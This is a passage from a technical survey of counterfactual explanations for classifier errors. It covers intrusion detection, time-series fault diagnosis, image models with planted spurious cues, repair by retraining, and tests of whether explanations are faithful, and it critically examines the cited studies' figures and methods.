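| Method | UNSW-NB15 (34 features) | CIC-DDoS-2019 (32 features) | CIC-IDS-2017 (49 features) |
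|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 0%; 6.5 | 0%; 6.3 | 0%; 32.9 |
| DiCE | 99%; 33.2 | 4%; 3.8 | 100%; 3.6 |
| Diffusion, faster version | 100%; 17.9 | 99%; 16.3 | 100%; 30.7 |

The first method failed completely, which is worrying because it is a plain gradient search like the one used on NSL-KDD. But each of its searches ended within about 0.04 seconds, so they may have stopped too early. Misclassified records may also be closer to the boundary than typical attacks, and therefore easier to flip. The diffusion method is much more reliable, but it changes at least half of the features, so its explanations are long.

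The counterfactuals from Galwaduge and Samarabandu's method can also be impossible. In one printed example, the original record has two packets in three microseconds and a matching rate of about 667,000 packets per second. The counterfactuals have one packet in one microsecond, which should give a million per second, but the listed rate is 0.04. The search changed packet count, duration and rate separately, although any two of them determine the third. Galwaduge and Samarabandu measure plausibility with an outlier score. Their method does well on it, but a good score evidently does not guarantee that a record is arithmetically consistent.

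The researchers summarise groups of alarms with rules instead of averages. They train a decision tree to separate the attacks from their counterfactuals, and each path through the tree becomes a rule that sets limits on a few features. Rules can preserve combinations that an average would lose, such as a high count together with a short duration. The researchers state in the abstract that the rules effectively filter out attacks, but they admit in the discussion that they did not test this.

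Li and colleagues also explain alarms. Their search penalises both the Mahalanobis distance and the L1 distance, and never changes fixed properties such as the protocol. They generate five counterfactuals per alarm and rank each feature by how many of the five changed it. This allows only six possible scores, so many features must tie, which may partly explain why the top-ten lists vary between runs.

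In one of their examples, the detector correctly flagged a flood attack, and the explanation was a short duration, short packet headers and a low average packet length. They checked the dataset and found that such floods do have shorter headers and more uniform packet sizes than benign traffic. The zero-duration finding from NSL-KDD lacks such a check. The example also shows that "duration too short" can explain a correct alarm as well as a false one, although the two cases used different data and models.

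In *Federated Temporal Attention Intelligence for Cyber-Resilient IoMT* (2026), a paper on networks of medical devices, the detector was 99.98% confident that a record was an attack that amplifies traffic by bouncing it off time servers. The smallest change that made the detector label the record "benign" altered four of 61 features, each by more than four standard deviations, for a combined distance of about nine. The paper argues that an attacker who made these changes would lose the amplification that defines the attack. An engineer could use such distances to judge how serious an error is. A false alarm nine standard deviations from "benign" would be a much more serious mistake than one at a distance of 0.5.

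*Privacy-Preserving Federated Temporal Graph Learning with Digital Twin--Guided Adaptive Deception* (2026) proposes using counterfactuals to audit false positives and false negatives in hospitals, but its examples are attacks that the detector caught.

Some of this work is based on very few cases. Evangelatos and colleagues compared their annealing search with LIME and a gradient search on a single abnormal device state, and the changes from their own method varied the most.

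### Swapping whole time series

A supercomputer node reports hundreds of measurements every few seconds, such as memory use and network traffic. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning on Multivariate Time Series Data*, Ates, Aksar and colleagues (2020) explain classifiers that use these measurements to diagnose faults. They replace whole time series with real ones, because changing individual measurements would produce series that no machine could generate.

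The method first looks for training examples that are close to the misclassified record and that the model correctly assigns to the desired class. It then copies series from one such example into the misclassified record, each time choosing the series that most raises the probability of the desired class, until that probability reaches 0.95. A faster version tries random combinations and keeps improving them. Most explanations contain fewer than three series, though some need up to ten. Each series is real, but the combined record may be impossible because it mixes series from two different runs.

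Ates and colleagues tested whether the explanation for one error would also correct others. They ran scientific programs on a supercomputer, added faults such as memory leaks and heavy network traffic, and trained a random forest (a collection of decision trees) to identify the faults from 45-second windows. For each misclassified window, they found the swaps that corrected it and applied them to every other window with the same true and predicted classes. On average, the swaps corrected more than 40% of these windows. Where the forest had confused one processor fault with a cache fault, the swaps found for any one error corrected all the others.

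This is a much better test of a group explanation than a chart of averages, because it reruns the model on each member of the group. But a swap gives every record the same new values, so it should transfer more easily than a fixed shift. Copying all the series would turn every record into the correctly classified example and fix 100% of the errors. The 40% figure would be more informative alongside a baseline that swaps the same number of randomly chosen series. Neighbouring windows from the same run also overlapped by 30 seconds, so some of the "other" errors may have been nearly the same data.

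In another test, they trained logistic regression models that used only five to nine of the measurements, so they knew which ones could affect the result. Their explanations listed only measurements that the model used, while LIME sometimes listed others. However, the greedy version of their method adds a measurement only if it raises the probability, so it could hardly have listed an unused one. The test is good evidence that the listed measurements affect the decision, but it did not involve the models' errors.

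Ates and colleagues also examined a run with a network fault that an autoencoder had misclassified as healthy. An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce healthy data and flags whatever it reproduces badly. To correct the error, they had to replace six network measurements with series that had more traffic. Changing the number of packets without changing the number of smaller units that make up the packets did not flip the label. They conclude that the fault was too weak for the autoencoder to detect, and that the autoencoder had learned that these measurements rise and fall together.

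Because the researchers had created the fault themselves, they could have tested this explanation by repeating the run with a stronger fault and checking whether the autoencoder detected it. They did not know what caused the classifier's error, even though they knew what was wrong with the computer in every run.

### Swapping parts of bird and dog images

*Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* applies the idea of copying real parts to photographs of similar species. Its method, FG-VCE (Fine-Grained Visual Contrastive Explanation), edits the output of a network's last convolutional layer. This output is a small grid, in which each cell holds numbers that describe one area of the image. For a misclassified image, FG-VCE works as follows:

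1. Weaken each cell in turn, along with its close neighbours, and record how much the model's prediction drops.
2. Select the cell with the largest drop.
3. Look through the most influential cells of 20 correctly classified images for one that is similar to the selected cell and also raises the probability of the true class.
4. Swap it in and run the rest of the network. Repeat until the label is right, or give up after 100 rounds.

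The paper calls the drop in the first step an approximate Shapley value. An exact Shapley value averages a cell's effect over many combinations of other cells, but FG-VCE measures that effect only with all the other cells present, so it can miss cells that matter only in combination.

FG-VCE then subtracts each grid, old and new, from the other to get one map for the wrong class and one for the right class, and weights each map by the cells' contributions. One network had labelled a cactus wren as a roadrunner. The wrong-class map highlighted the head, and the right-class map highlighted the area around the feet. The paper concludes that the head led the network to "roadrunner" and that the feet determined the change to "cactus wren".

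Both maps can be nonzero only in cells that FG-VCE replaced, so the highlighted feet contain material from another photograph and show what this image lacked there. After this layer, ResNet-50, one of the two networks tested, normally only averages over the grid and takes one weighted sum. The class scores are then linear in the cells, and a cell has the same effect wherever it is. A cell copied from another bird's foot would raise the score for "cactus wren" just as much if it replaced part of the head. The location on the map is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, and the explanation doesn't cover how the earlier layers produced the cells.

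#### Insertion and deletion scores

The paper evaluates its maps with two standard tests, using 500 images. The deletion test starts with the original image and replaces 1.8% of the pixels at a time with blurred ones, starting with those the map ranks highest. If those pixels matter, the model's score for the class should fall quickly. The usual summary is the area under the score's curve, so lower is better. The insertion test starts with a blurred image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first. The class score should then rise quickly, so higher is better.

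The paper compares FG-VCE with 12 other methods on bird and dog images. The table shows the best competitor in each case.

| Images and network | Insertion: FG-VCE | Insertion: best other | Deletion: FG-VCE | Deletion: best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, ResNet-50 | 43.02 | 41.31 (FG-CAM) | 10.27 | 11.14 (CCE) |
| Birds, VGG-16 | 34.25 | 39.26 (FG-CAM) | 9.89 | 10.79 (CCE) |
| Dogs, ResNet-50 | 42.15 | 39.62 (FG-CAM) | 12.08 | 11.24 (SCOUT) |
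| Dogs, VGG-16 | 41.58 | 39.02 (CCE) | 12.06 | 11.13 (guided backpropagation) |

FG-VCE wins five of the eight comparisons, mostly by one to three points, and the paper gives no margins of error. FG-VCE also wins all four comparisons on a third measure, the compact activation score, which the paper introduces. This score rewards maps that cover few cells, which gives FG-VCE a built-in advantage because its maps cover only the replaced cells.

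Two of the paper's tables list different deletion scores for FG-VCE on birds with ResNet-50. The score is 10.27 in the main table but 9.27 in a second table, which shows the effect of removing the component that weakens one cell at a time. Without that component, the score is 10.14. The discrepancy affects the paper's conclusions because the component improves the deletion score if 9.27 is correct, but makes it slightly worse if 10.27 is correct.

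The second table also lists the second network as VGG-19 instead of VGG-16. For one competing method, the listed deletion score changes from 12.57 to 5.89 when the component is added, and the compactness score changes from 5.12 to 11.71, but the two new values appear to be swapped. According to the text, the component consistently improves explanations, but SCOUT's deletion score on the VGG network gets worse, from 13.12 to 13.97. FG-VCE is probably competitive with the best of the other methods, but the results don't support a more precise ranking.

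We would learn little about errors even from correct scores, because they measure whether the highlighted pixels support a class, which is also worth measuring for correctly classified images. The paper describes its regions as highly interpretable for people but reports no user study.

### Different causes can give the same list

The normal connections that the model misclassified as denial of service in the NSL-KDD experiment had high counts and zero durations. At least four causes could have produced these errors, and each would give the same list of features. The training data may have contained too few normal connections like these. Someone may have mislabelled such connections as attacks. The model may have been too simple to use the features that distinguish them from attacks. Or their recorded features may be the same as those of attacks, in which case no classifier could separate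 them.

Each cause calls for a different repair: collecting more data, correcting labels, changing the model or measuring something new. The corrected sample doesn't help an engineer choose a repair, because it depends only on where the boundary is, and any of the four causes could produce the same boundary.

One could test a suspected cause by repairing it and seeing whether the errors disappear. Marino and colleagues left using their explanations to improve accuracy for future research. Such a test would need a control, since adding any normal traffic to the training data might reduce false alarms. If adding 1,000 short, busy normal connections removed far more of the errors than adding 1,000 randomly chosen normal ones, that would be good evidence for the first cause. A more direct approach is to build a known cause into a model, then count how often the corrections point to it.

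## Experiments in which the cause of the error was planted

Researchers plant a cause by training a model on data in which a false cue predicts the label. For example, every dog in the training data might be standing in snow. The model learns to rely on the snow and then misclassifies many dogs photographed indoors. The researchers know the right answer because they chose the cue, so they explain each error and count how many of the explanations include snow.

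This count means little unless the model relies on the cue. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues check this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) by adding the cue to images that lack it and that the model has not assigned to the cue's class. If more than 85% of these images switch to that class, the researchers treat the model as relying on the cue.

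The design also needs a control model, trained without the planted cue. A method might list snow for dogs regardless of what the model has learned, for example because "snow" and "dog" overlap inside the network. If snow appears just as often in the control model's explanations, its appearance is not evidence that the method found the planted cause.

### Corrections made of named concepts

Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2022), in *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, applied this design to corrections. Their method, CCE, changes the activations in a late layer of the network rather than the pixels, moving them along directions that represent concepts such as stripes, snow or greenness.

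To find a concept's vector, they ran 100 images that show the concept and 100 that don't through the network, then trained a linear classifier to separate the two sets in the chosen layer. The vector is perpendicular to that classifier's boundary. They defined 170 concepts and kept the 168 whose classifiers reached at least 70% accuracy on new images.

Let $z$ be the layer's output for a misclassified image, $t$ the rest of the network and $y$ the true class. CCE looks for the amounts $u_i$ of each concept that solve

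$$\min_{u}\; H\Big(y,\; t\big(z+\textstyle\sum_i u_i\tilde c_i\big)\Big)+\alpha\|u\|_1+\beta\|u\|_2 \qquad\text{subject to}\qquad u_i^{\min}\le u_i\le u_i^{\max}.$$

As in the search over features, the cross-entropy $H$ pushes the model towards the true class. The other two terms penalise large changes, and the L1 term also keeps the list short. Abid and colleagues use $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.01$. They scale each vector $\tilde c_i$ so that one unit is the largest amount of the concept in the images used to learn it.

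The limits stop the search from adding a concept that the image already shows, or removing one that it lacks. Let $m_i$ be the image's signed distance from the concept classifier's boundary, positive if the concept is present, and let $d_i$ be the largest such distance in the data. If $m_i$ is positive, the upper limit is zero. Otherwise it is $(d_i - m_i)/d_i$. For example, if an image's signed distance for snow is −1 and the largest in the data is 2, the search can add at most 1.5 units of snow. Each unit raises the distance by 2, so this brings the image to 2.

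Abid and colleagues show the effect of the limits using models trained on images of dogs with either water or a bed. When they tested concepts one at a time without the limits, both water and bed ranked high for every misclassified dog, even one already in water. With the limits, the score for water fell in that image.

CCE produces a list of concepts and amounts but no corrected image. Its objective also doesn't require the label to change, and the main results measure only which concepts rank highest, so they don't show how many of the corrections are valid.

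### Results for 20 planted cues

Abid and colleagues trained classifiers for five animals on 750 images each. In each of 20 scenarios, one animal appeared in the training images only with one cue, such as dogs with snow or cats with keyboards. They then explained 50 misclassified images of that animal without the cue, and checked whether the cue was among the top three concepts in each explanation.

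| Method | Share of errors with the cue in the top three | Typical rank of the cue |
|---|---|---|
| CCE | 0.95 | 1.85 |
| CCE, one concept at a time | 0.91 | 2.00 |
| CoCoX | 0.73 | 4.63 |
| CCE on the control model | 0.04 | 32.3 |
| Random choice | 0.02 | 82.65 |

The public code for CoCoX, an earlier concept-based method, lacked the algorithm, so Abid and colleagues rebuilt it from the description. The original might have done better or worse than their version.

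The control model is a much fairer baseline than random choice, because even without a planted cue, the tested concept typically ranked about 32nd of 168, far above the middle. The control's scores for the separate scenarios average 0.07, although the summary reports 0.04. Most of that average comes from birds with water (0.66) and dogs with horses (0.50), while 17 of the 20 scenarios score zero. Finding water for 96% of the bird errors is therefore weaker evidence than finding snow for 100% of the dog errors, where the control scored zero.

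Searching over all the concepts together, as CCE does, seems to add little. Testing them one at a time did as well or better in 14 of the 20 scenarios. Nearly all of CCE's lead in average score comes from the scenario of dogs with chairs, where CCE scored 0.98 and testing one at a time scored 0.36.

The test was also easier than it looks, because Abid and colleagues trained only the final layer of a network that already recognised many kinds of objects. The planted cue could therefore only be in that layer's weights. CCE edits the input to that layer, so it only had to explain a linear classifier. In a linear model, errors of one kind tend to have similar corrections, so the 50 errors in a scenario are far from 50 independent tests.

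#### Whether the cue caused each error

A score of 95% can overstate the share of errors that the missing cue caused. On average, the models correctly classified 82% of images with the cue and 50% of images without it. If the two sets of images are otherwise similar, about 18 of every 50 errors would have happened even with the cue present. The missing cue then explains just under two-thirds of the errors, yet CCE listed it for nearly all of them. For elephants with buildings, accuracy fell only from 82% to 72% when the building was missing, but CCE listed "building" in the top three for every error.

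CCE is therefore good at finding a concept that shifts the model's decision, but much worse at identifying which errors that concept caused. A smaller test by Abid and colleagues is more informative about individual errors. They took 25 photographs of Granny Smith apples and gradually turned them grey. The network's training images had shown this variety only in colour. As the green disappeared, the network's probability for the right class fell and CCE's score for adding greenness rose. Since nothing else in each image had changed, the loss of colour must have caused any new error.

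Weaker cues were harder to find, but CCE still identified the cue in most scenarios when only about 20% of the training images contained it. CCE also ranked the cue highly when computing a single correction for a whole batch of errors. Here, Abid and colleagues average the limits over the batch, so the shared correction can add snow to an image that already has snow.

### When the list lacks the true cue

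CCE can list only the concepts in its bank. To test the effect of this limit, Abid and colleagues removed the planted cue from the bank and repeated the 20 scenarios. For dogs with beds, the top five concepts became sofa, dog, bedclothes, muzzle and headboard, from which an engineer could probably guess the cause.

For dogs with snow, the top five were mountain, car, dog, minibike and headlight. "Mountain" hints at snow, but three of the five relate to vehicles. When the planted cue was a car, the list was bus, headlight, motorbike, fence and coach. An engineer who saw the snow list might suspect cars and collect the wrong images. Abid and colleagues say that nearly all of the lists hint at the cue, but they did not ask anyone to guess the cue from them.

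Concepts like "dog" and "muzzle" pose a different problem. Strengthening them in a picture of a dog makes the network more likely to output "dog", but the engineer can't learn from this what to repair. These concepts sometimes took the top two places even when the bank included the true cue, which is one reason the experiment counted the top three.

### The medical cases

Abid and colleagues also applied CCE to two medical models whose errors had no planted cause. One classified photographs of skin into 114 conditions with 20% accuracy. For one condition, allergic contact dermatitis, the training data had 259 images of the lightest skin types, 137 of intermediate types and 24 of the darkest. The test set had 24 misclassified images of this condition on dark skin. In 23 of them, "dark skin type" was among the three concepts whose removal would help most.

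This is consistent with a model harmed by unbalanced data, but it is weaker evidence than the planted cues. A model with 20% accuracy would probably have misclassified many of these images even with balanced data. Dark skin was also present in all 24 images, so the limits always allowed the search to remove it. Abid and colleagues do not report how often the concept appears for dark-skinned patients whom the model classified correctly. CCE also sometimes suggested concepts such as "water" or "ashcan" for skin images. Abid and colleagues advise users to discard these, but a user who does so is judging explanations by their plausibility rather than their faithfulness to the model.

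The other model looked for a collapsed lung in chest X-rays and was trained only on images taken from the front or back. Abid and colleagues selected 150 misclassified X-rays taken from the side at another hospital. In all 150, removing the concept "lateral view" would have helped most. A cardiologist would expect such a model to fail on side views, but the researchers had chosen the images for being side views, so the explanation recovered their selection criterion. Side views that the model classified correctly would have provided a control.

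### Planted faults that explanations did not reveal

In the CCE experiments, the researchers knew which concept to look for, but an engineer usually does not. Two studies used other kinds of explanation to test whether people could spot a planted fault.

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) trained a network on birds in front of sky and dogs in front of bamboo. The network learned the backgrounds so well that it could sort pictures of empty sky and bamboo forest with 97% accuracy. Heatmaps, which show how much each pixel affects the model's output, highlighted the background. But in a study with 54 participants, the heatmaps were not enough to make people reject a faulty model.

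The participants acted as quality testers for dog-breed classifiers and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model for sale. The median ratings with three kinds of heatmap were 4, 4 and 3 for the normal model and 2, 2 and 3 for the model with the false cue. Most participants noticed that the heatmaps highlighted unexpected parts of the image, but some still recommended the model.

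Wrong labels were harder to detect. Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10% of the training labels in the bird and dog data, then compared heatmaps of the same image from two models, one trained with the image's correct label and the other with a wrong one. The heatmaps looked alike, with similarity scores of 0.73 to 0.99, where 1 means identical. Participants did reject a model trained on wrong labels, but mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong.

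In the 2022 experiments, the false cues were a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. About 200 people rated dog-breed models on the same five-point scale, and the researchers warned only one group about possible false cues. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
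|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only people who had the warning and saw concept scores clearly rejected the faulty model. TCAV uses the same kind of concept vectors as CCE, so this result is somewhat encouraging for CCE, provided the engineer already suspects the right cue. When Adebayo and colleagues left the planted cue out of TCAV's concepts, the scores for the remaining concepts did not differ significantly between faulty and normal models. CCE did better when the cue was missing from its bank, perhaps because the bank included concepts similar to many of the cues, such as sofas for beds. A list of clinical concepts contains nothing similar to a hospital tag. TCAV also failed to detect the blurred background even with blur on its list.

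Heatmaps also produced false alarms. On dog photographs with a tag, Adebayo and colleagues compared plain gradient heatmaps with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. The similarity was 0.71 for a model that relied on the tag and 0.76 for a normal model that ignored it. The score of 0.71 would have looked like a success without the normal model for comparison.

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) object to such similarity scores. In a simple test with artificial explanations, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the measure for known cues, almost as high as the 1.000 for ideal heatmaps. They suggest training a classifier to tell from an explanation whether it came from a faulty model. For each cue, they trained 100 models with it and 100 without, and kept 30 of each for testing.

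On images of simple shapes, their classifier was right for 72% to 83% of heatmaps and 80% to 89% of influential examples, where guessing would give 50%. It often succeeded even when the image did not contain the cue. Explanations therefore contain information about hidden faults that people often cannot see. But this approach needs a collection of models with the fault, which an engineer who doesn't suspect it would have no reason to build.

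None of these studies tested corrected samples, so the failures they found apply to them only by analogy. Abid and colleagues left user studies to future work.

#### Cues that nobody planted

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tried to find false cues automatically with SpRAy, a method that groups images with similar heatmaps so that a person can see which strategies a model uses. SpRAy gave usable labels for only five of nine datasets. Even for those five, automatic grouping almost never worked, and they usually had to outline the groups by eye, which is easier for someone who already knows the cue.

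Some of the failures suggest that the planted-cue design can count a faithful explanation as wrong. In images of tissue from two hospitals, the intended cue was each hospital's colour tint, but SpRAy grouped images that had a black bar across part of the picture. The bar appeared only in images of healthy tissue. In portraits, the intended cue was gender, but SpRAy grouped people by background colour. Small samples can contain such accidental cues, and the model may well use them.

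### Whether acting on the explanation removes the errors

Abid and colleagues did not retrain their models after identifying the cues. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, do use counterfactuals for repair. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but relied on unrelated signals.) Their method, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), works as follows:

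1. Take a training image and search for a small, realistic change that makes the model output the other class.
2. Ask a teacher, who may be a person or another model, whether the image now really belongs to that class.
3. If it does not, add the changed image to the training data with its original label. Otherwise discard it.
4. Retrain the model on the larger dataset.

For example, the search might change the model's prediction from "not smiling" to "smiling" by darkening a watermark and leaving the mouth unchanged. The teacher still labels the image "not smiling", so the model learns from a new example in which the watermark is misleading. This search usually starts from a correctly classified image and creates a misclassified one, which is the reverse of error correction.

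*Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) concludes that a model must rely on a false cue whenever the teacher keeps the original label. This conclusion is too strong, because the change to the input could also be adversarial.

Delzer and Bender compare CFKD with four other repair methods on nine datasets. In the symmetric versions, the cue matches the class in 98% of images. In the asymmetric versions, the cue varies freely in one class and is nearly constant in the other. The scores below are the model's accuracy averaged over the four combinations of class and cue, so a model that uses only the cue gets about 50%.

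| Dataset and false cue | Before repair | After CFKD | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, background brightness (symmetric) | 51.1% | 94.5% | 79.6% |
| Squares (asymmetric) | 68.1% | 91.5% | 92.4% |
| Smiling, watermark (symmetric) | 51.3% | 79.6% | 68.7% |
| Smiling (asymmetric) | 59.4% | 86.6% | 80.5% |
| Blond hair, gender (symmetric) | 72.7% | 79.1% | 74.5% |
| Blond hair (asymmetric) | 76.2% | 87.2% | 78.6% |
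| Cancer in tissue, hospital tint (symmetric) | 55.3% | 78.7% | 81.3% |
| Cancer in tissue (asymmetric) | 75.4% | 75.4% | 81.8% |
| Ovarian follicles, size | 72.5% | 83.9% | 82.7% |

CFKD came first on six of the nine, even though only the other methods received correct labels for the cue. Nobody planted the cue in the follicle dataset. Growing follicles tend to be larger than immature ones, but biologists distinguish them by their layers of cells.

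Both authors also worked on the 2025 paper, so the study is not an independent replication, despite its title. The two papers report CFKD results for the symmetric datasets and the follicles that are identical to the last decimal. However, they report different starting points for the follicles, 65.9% in 2025 and 72.5% in 2026, so the gain is either 18 or 11 percentage points. The new evidence comes from the four asymmetric datasets, and CFKD substantially improved results on three of them.

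A larger concern is that the teacher for these results was a model trained on data without the false correlation. An engineer who had such data could train on it directly. Bender and colleagues also tested a human teacher on the squares, and this improved the model, though less than the artificial teacher did. However, interpreting images of squares takes no expertise, unlike interpreting tissue samples.

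#### Whether the gains come from the explanations

Retraining on any altered images might help, so the repair also needs a control. Bender and colleagues tried a teacher that accepted or rejected images at random, and the model's accuracy fell to chance. They conclude that the repair depends on the teacher's knowledge. But a random teacher also adds wrongly labelled images, so this control mainly shows that wrong labels harm the model.

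The paper also tests random changes made with the same image generator, which is a better comparison. These raised accuracy from 51.1% to 54.9% on the squares and from 51.3% to 63.1% on the smiling faces, and had no effect on the other three datasets. CFKD reached 94.5% on the squares and 79.6% on the smiling faces, so changes aimed at the model's decision boundary are much more useful than random ones.

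In *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations*, Sadiku, Chitranshi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on realistic counterfactuals that carried the wrong target label instead of the original one. The classifiers still labelled unaltered images correctly and were significantly less biased towards false cues. A drop in bias after training on counterfactuals therefore doesn't prove that anyone identified the cue correctly.

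The search method also matters greatly. On the symmetric tissue images, Bender and colleagues replaced their own search with three others. One left accuracy at 55.3%, and the other two lowered it to 48.4% and 50.8%. On the squares, two of the three had no effect. According to Bender and colleagues, the older methods sometimes fail to converge, produce too little variety or favour features that cover few pixels. An engineer using one of them could wrongly conclude that a model has no false cue because the search failed to find it.

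The gain was smaller for a foundation model, a large network pretrained on many images. CFKD raised the accuracy of a linear classifier on top of one such model for tissue images from 70.6% to 75.2%. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) uses the same repair loop with a different image generator.

On the asymmetric tissue images, CFKD did not improve average accuracy, and accuracy in the worst group fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender inspected the counterfactuals to find out why. As expected, some changed the cells and others mainly the tint, and they looked realistic. Without a pathologist's knowledge, Delzer and Bender could not tell which counterfactuals were wrong, so they had no clear way to fix the method.

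## Tests of whether the explanation is faithful to the model

An engineer who has only a trained model and an error can still check a correction against the model, even without being able to introduce a known cause of the error. The strongest tests rerun the model on the corrected sample, or on the original sample with only part of the change applied. Weaker tests check how the search method behaves in general, so they give no direct evidence about the particular error.

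### Running the corrected sample again

The simplest test is to run the model on $\hat{x}$ written as a valid record, with proper categories, whole-number counts and every value within its range. If the model assigns the correct label, the listed changes together correct the error.

Some methods often fail this test. *CONFEX* (Bilkhoo, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on German credit records. The method of Wachter and colleagues produced the intended label in 84% of cases, while an exact solver always did. Its corrections had an average length of 0.40, compared with 1.69 for the solver, although no valid correction can be shorter than the solver's. Bilkhoo and colleagues attribute such gaps to invalid corrections, but the 16% of cases with the wrong label can hardly explain a gap this large. Many of the other 84% probably contain category values that no real record could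 have, which the solver rules out. In the comparison by Pal and colleagues, DeepFool mostly returned points with the right label but forbidden values.

A correction can be valid and still be much longer than necessary. One method Pal and colleagues tested, a gradient attack followed by a bisection step, returned a valid counterfactual in 93.6% of cases, but its length was within 5% of the shortest known in only 41.1% of cases.

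### Comparing its length with the true minimum

For a small network, an exact solver may be able to find the shortest valid correction to compare with the one a search found. If the solver runs out of time, a proven lower bound still limits how far the search's result can be from the shortest length. For example, if the search finds a correction of length 1.22 and the solver proves that none is shorter than 1.0, the search's correction is at most 22% longer than the shortest.

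Ordinary searches miss the minimum by widely varying amounts. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) computed exact minima for a very small digit classifier, and in many cases these were 30% or 40% shorter than the best result from iterative attacks. For a pool of strong attacks, *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) reports a much smaller average excess of 4.09% on digits and 2.21% on small colour photographs. Keeping the best of several searches probably explains part of the difference. Where solvers had certified the minimum, the search by Pal and colleagues came within 5% of it in 99.0% of cases for L1, 95.9% for L2 and 92.3% for L∞. They used only correctly classified inputs, so the figures may differ for misclassified ones.

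There is no general guarantee that the counterfactual a search finds is almost as close to the input as the nearest one. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) describes a result that, for ReLU networks with $n$ neurons, any polynomial-time method can, in the worst case, return a counterfactual about $\ln n$ times as far away as the nearest. For 1,000 neurons, that factor is about seven. Fast lower bounds on the distance to the nearest counterfactual are often loose too. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) found a significant gap between the best such bounds and the true minimum even on small networks, and the gap grew with depth.

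Even a nearly minimal correction can list the wrong feature. Suppose a network flags a connection only if its count $c$ and error rate $e$ are both above average:

$$s = \min(c, e) = c - \max(0,\, c - e).$$

The network wrongly flags a normal connection with count $c = 1.00$ and error rate $e = 1.02$. The nearest correction lowers the count by 1.00, but lowering the error rate by 1.02 also corrects the classification. If a search returns the second correction, the change is only 2% larger than the nearest one, but the explanation lists a different feature.

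### Applying or undoing part of the change

To find out which changes matter, an engineer can apply only the top-ranked ones to $x_0$, or start from $\hat{x}$ and undo them one at a time. These tests resemble the insertion and deletion tests for image saliency maps, but use the values that the search found instead of blurred pixels.

In the earlier three-feature linear model, with weights $(-1, 2, 2)$, the flagged connection scores 3. Its correction raises duration by 1/3 and lowers count and error rate by 2/3 each. The change in duration lowers the score by 1/3, which is 1/9 of the total shift, and each of the other two changes lowers it by 4/3, which is 4/9 of the total. Undoing the change in duration alone raises the score to 1/3, and undoing either of the others alone raises it to 4/3. The label is wrong again each time, so every listed feature seems necessary.

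Every listed feature was certain to be necessary, because undoing a change moves the sample closer to $x_0$, and if the closer sample had the right label, the original correction would not have been the nearest. The same argument applies to a multilayer network, as long as the distance penalises each feature separately, as it does when $Q$ is diagonal. So this result shows very little about an L2 minimum. If a feature turns out to be unnecessary, the search has overshot the nearest correction.

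How far the search goes past the decision boundary can also affect which features seem necessary. Suppose the score is the log-odds of "attack" and the search continues until the log-odds of "normal" reach 1, as DiCE does. The changes then lower the score by 4 in total, to −1, and the change to duration accounts for 4/9 of a point. Without that change, the score is −5/9 and the label is still right, so duration now seems unnecessary, although neither the model nor the error has changed.

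The shares are more informative, so an engineer should report them (here 11%, 44% and 44%). It also helps to know how long the correction becomes when only some features may change. Leaving range limits aside, the lengths in this example are:

| Features that may change | Length of the shortest correction |
|---|---|
| Duration | 3.00 |
| Connection count | 1.50 |
| Duration and count | 1.34 |
| Count and error rate | 1.06 |
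| All three | 1.00 |

Leaving out duration makes the correction only 6% longer, so duration hardly matters for this error. No feature is strictly necessary, since a large enough change in any one of them would correct the error. One can test whether a feature is strictly necessary in a network by fixing it at its original value and using an exact solver to check whether any correction remains.

#### Dividing the score change in a multilayer network

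In a linear model, a change has the same effect on the score whatever the other features do. In an MLP its effect can depend on which other changes came first, so the shares are ambiguous. Take a network with the score

$$s = 1 - \max(0,\, d + 2l - 4),$$

where $d$ is duration and $l$ is the number of successful logins, both standardised. An average connection, with $d = l = 0$, scores 1, and its nearest correction is +1 in duration and +2 in logins. Neither change has any effect alone, because the unit's input does not rise above zero. Together they lower the score by 1. Whichever change comes second therefore gets all the credit.

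Shapley values, which come from game theory, average a feature's effect over every possible order. Let $x_S$ be the original input with the changes in set $S$ applied, and let $k$ be the number of changes. The share of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(k-|S|-1)!}{k!}\,\big[s(x_S) - s(x_{S\cup\{i\}})\big].$$

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, name the four axioms behind this division. Efficiency means the shares add up to the whole change, symmetry means features with identical effects get equal shares, linearity means the shares for a sum of two scores are the sums of the separate shares, and null player means a feature with no effect gets nothing. In this example, duration and logins get half each.

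A second method changes all the features together, moving in a straight line from $x_0$ to $\hat{x}$, and adds up each feature's effect along the way:

$$\psi_i = -(\hat{x}_i - x_{0,i})\int_0^1 \frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i}\big(x_0 + t(\hat{x}-x_0)\big)\,dt.$$

The unit switches on only after four-fifths of the distance. Over the last fifth, duration rises by 0.2 and lowers the score by 0.2, while logins rise by 0.4 and lower it by 0.8. This method therefore gives duration 20% of the credit, while the other gives it 50%. In the linear example, both methods give 1/9, 4/9 and 4/9.

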